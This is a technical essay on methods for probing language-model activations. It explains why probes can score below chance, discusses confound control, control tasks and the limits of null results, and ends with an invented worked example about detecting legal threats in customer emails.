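Carefully balanced datasets can consistently push a probe's accuracy below chance. Some probes in Marks's XOR experiments scored well below 50 percent, and the discussion under the post traced this to the random split between training and test data. The data were 1,500 statements about cities and their 1,500 negations, and LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so the probes could easily pick up incidental details. For example, ten statements might mention India, five true and five false. If the training set gets all five true ones and three false ones, the probe learns to associate India with truth. The two left for testing are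 both false, so this association pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. Marks reran the experiment with 10,000 independently generated inputs to check that the very low scores would not come back in a larger dataset.

*The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a classifier's accuracy is zero. An experiment has four runs, and each presents conditions A and B once, in the order AB, AB, BA, BA. The measurement is 10 for whichever condition comes first and 20 for whichever comes second. Both conditions average 15, so a t-test finds no difference. But if the analyst holds out an AB run, A comes second in two of the three remaining runs. The classifier learns that A goes with 20 and gets both held-out trials wrong. Holding out one AB and one BA run together gives an accuracy of exactly 50 percent.

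To find such problems, Görgen and colleagues run the same analysis on design variables as on the data. In their example, cross-validation on the trial number alone gives 0 percent accuracy, which exposes the fault. A prober can likewise replace the activations with text length, template number or the position of the correct answer. The experimenter can run this test without a network and before collecting any data.

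Trying to remove a confound can cause the same problem. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to identify a person's sex from brain scans after regressing out brain size. Fitting that regression to the whole dataset lowered the scores, sometimes significantly below chance. Fitting it within each cross-validation fold removed the bias. Subtracting the effect of text length from activations before probing calls for the same per-fold fitting.

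Other below-chance scores do reflect real structure. In an XOR arrangement, one example sits at each corner of a square, and diagonally opposite corners share a class. If one corner is held out, the average of its own class is the opposite corner and the average of the other class is the centre, which is nearer, so a difference-of-means probe misclassifies every held-out corner. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) reports 0 percent accuracy on three datasets built from XORs when the classifier trained on all but one example.

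A correlation can also reverse between the training and test data. Jayabahu's probe for a secret bit scored 0.006 because of such a reversal. Marks's post raises a subtler way this can happen, involving XORs. Let a be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let b be +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Their product ab carries the same information as their XOR. Suppose the network represents a with strength p along one direction and ab with strength q along another. If all the training statements are plain, a and ab are identical, so a difference-of-means probe uses both directions. Its score for a new statement is p²a + q²ab. For negated statements this becomes (p² − q²)a, so the probe falls to chance if p = q and ranks the statements backwards if q is larger. Training on both plain and negated statements fixes this.

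Scores from shuffled labels help to separate these explanations. If they are also centred below 0.5, the cause is the way the folds are built. If they are centred on 0.5 while the real score is far below it, a balanced design or a reversed correlation is more likely. One of Etzel's readers had this second pattern, with about 30 percent accuracy on real brain data and 50 percent on shuffled data. Etzel suspected mislabelled data or some other processing error, and advised running a positive control and then checking the balance of each fold. A new, independently collected test set will show which explanation is correct. A reversed correlation will persist there if the new data come from the same source as the old test set, while a score caused by the split will return to about 0.5 if there is no signal. Reversing the probe's direction and reporting an AUC of 0.65 instead of 0.35 is legitimate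 only after this test.

### What a passed control leaves open

The control may be easier to read than the target, so a procedure that passes the control may still fail on the target. Sion's control used a state that the prompt attached directly to the chosen move, while the target depended on following several rules. Several controls of graded difficulty are better than one, because the hardest one the procedure still detects gives a rough idea of what it could have missed.

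A stronger probe risks the opposite error, because with enough capacity and data it can compute the answer from activations that merely preserve the input. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to detect this. In a control task, each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In one layer studied by Voita and Titov, the two accuracies were close, at 97.5 and 91.9 percent. But transmitting the labels with the probe's help took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control, so the real labels were far easier to learn.

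Sion ran into a related problem after changing the probe to compare activations recorded at the state names. The new probe identified the rejected route's state in 69 percent of pairs. But each graph had only two states at that depth, so a control that found the chosen state and picked the other was right in 82 percent. The probe's score is therefore not evidence that it had read anything about the rejected route.

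Rejecting meaningless candidates doesn't validate the ones a test accepts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) assigned each sparse autoencoder latent a meaning based on the next token that was most overrepresented when the latent was active. The test rejected all 16 deliberately meaningless latents. But when the researchers removed the accepted latents from the network one at a time, only 45 percent specifically affected the prediction of their assigned token, compared with 0.5 percent of matched controls. Passing the test therefore made a token-specific causal effect more likely but did not establish one.

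Researchers disagree about how much a negative result can establish. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that a probe which gives two different activations the same output cannot certify that the network fails to distinguish them. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, so it can never rule out every signal. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) accordingly allows a negative result to support only "not established". That is right for the claim that a network lacks a piece of information altogether, but too strict for narrower claims, such as "this layer holds no linear signal as readable as the control". Sion argues that a sensitive and well-powered null result must be allowed to count against a specific hypothesis, since otherwise no experiment could.

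### A worked diagnosis

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether one 4,096-dimensional layer of a language model encodes threats of legal action in customer emails. The team has 200 labelled emails, 10 percent of which contain such threats. It trains a ridge probe on 160 emails and tests it on the other 40, which include 4 threats. The probe's accuracy is 90 percent and its AUC is 0.55.

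The accuracy is not useful evidence, because calling every email harmless would also be right 36 times in 40. The AUC has a standard error of about 0.15, so its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.85. Moving a single threat from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUC by 0.25. The result would have been significant only if the AUC had been about 0.75 or higher. In the two-cloud model, a probe of a signal that supports an AUC of 0.98 would reach 0.75 about one time in four if all 4,096 dimensions were equally noisy, and about nine times in ten if the noise were equivalent to 220 dimensions. The team does not know which assumption about the noise is closer to the truth.

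The team runs the checks and finds that the saved activations reproduce the model's output and that repeated runs match. The probe fits its training set perfectly, as it would with any labels on 160 emails. The team then switches to five-fold cross-validation, keeping all the harmless emails. Each fold has four threats, so all 20 serve as test examples, and the team averages the AUC over the folds. The difference of means scores 0.60, the ridge probe 0.58 and a small nonlinear network 0.56. With shuffled labels, the ridge probe averages 0.50. One shuffle in twenty exceeds 0.64, and about one in six scores at least the 0.58 that the ridge probe gets with the real labels.

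There is no separate ceiling to measure, because the training and test emails come from the same source. A randomly initialised network scores 0.53, but there are too few threats for that score to be informative. When the team asks the model directly whether each email threatens legal action, its answers reach an AUC of 0.92. The model can evidently recognize threats when asked, but it may not do so at this layer or without the question.

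A positive control tests whether the experiment could have detected a signal. The team knows that a probe trained on 10,000 balanced labels detects complaints from the same layer with an AUC of 0.94. It draws 100 random sets of 200 emails, each with 20 complaints, and repeats the whole procedure on each set. The average AUC is 0.62, and only 40 of the 100 sets give a significant result. The experiment would therefore miss a signal as readable as complaints about 60% of the time.

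The result is inconclusive because the experiment was too small. The team cannot say that the layer lacks the information, and an AUC of 0.58 is no evidence that the layer contains it.

The team can also use the control to decide how large the next experiment should be. With 1,000 emails and 100 complaints, the average AUC rises to 0.74 and the result is significant in nearly every set. The team labels 800 more emails and finds 80 more threats. If the new AUC is 0.66, the original null result was a false negative. If it is 0.52, with an interval from about 0.45 to 0.59, the team can report that the probe would almost certainly have detected a linear signal as readable as the one for complaints, but might have missed a weaker or nonlinear signal.
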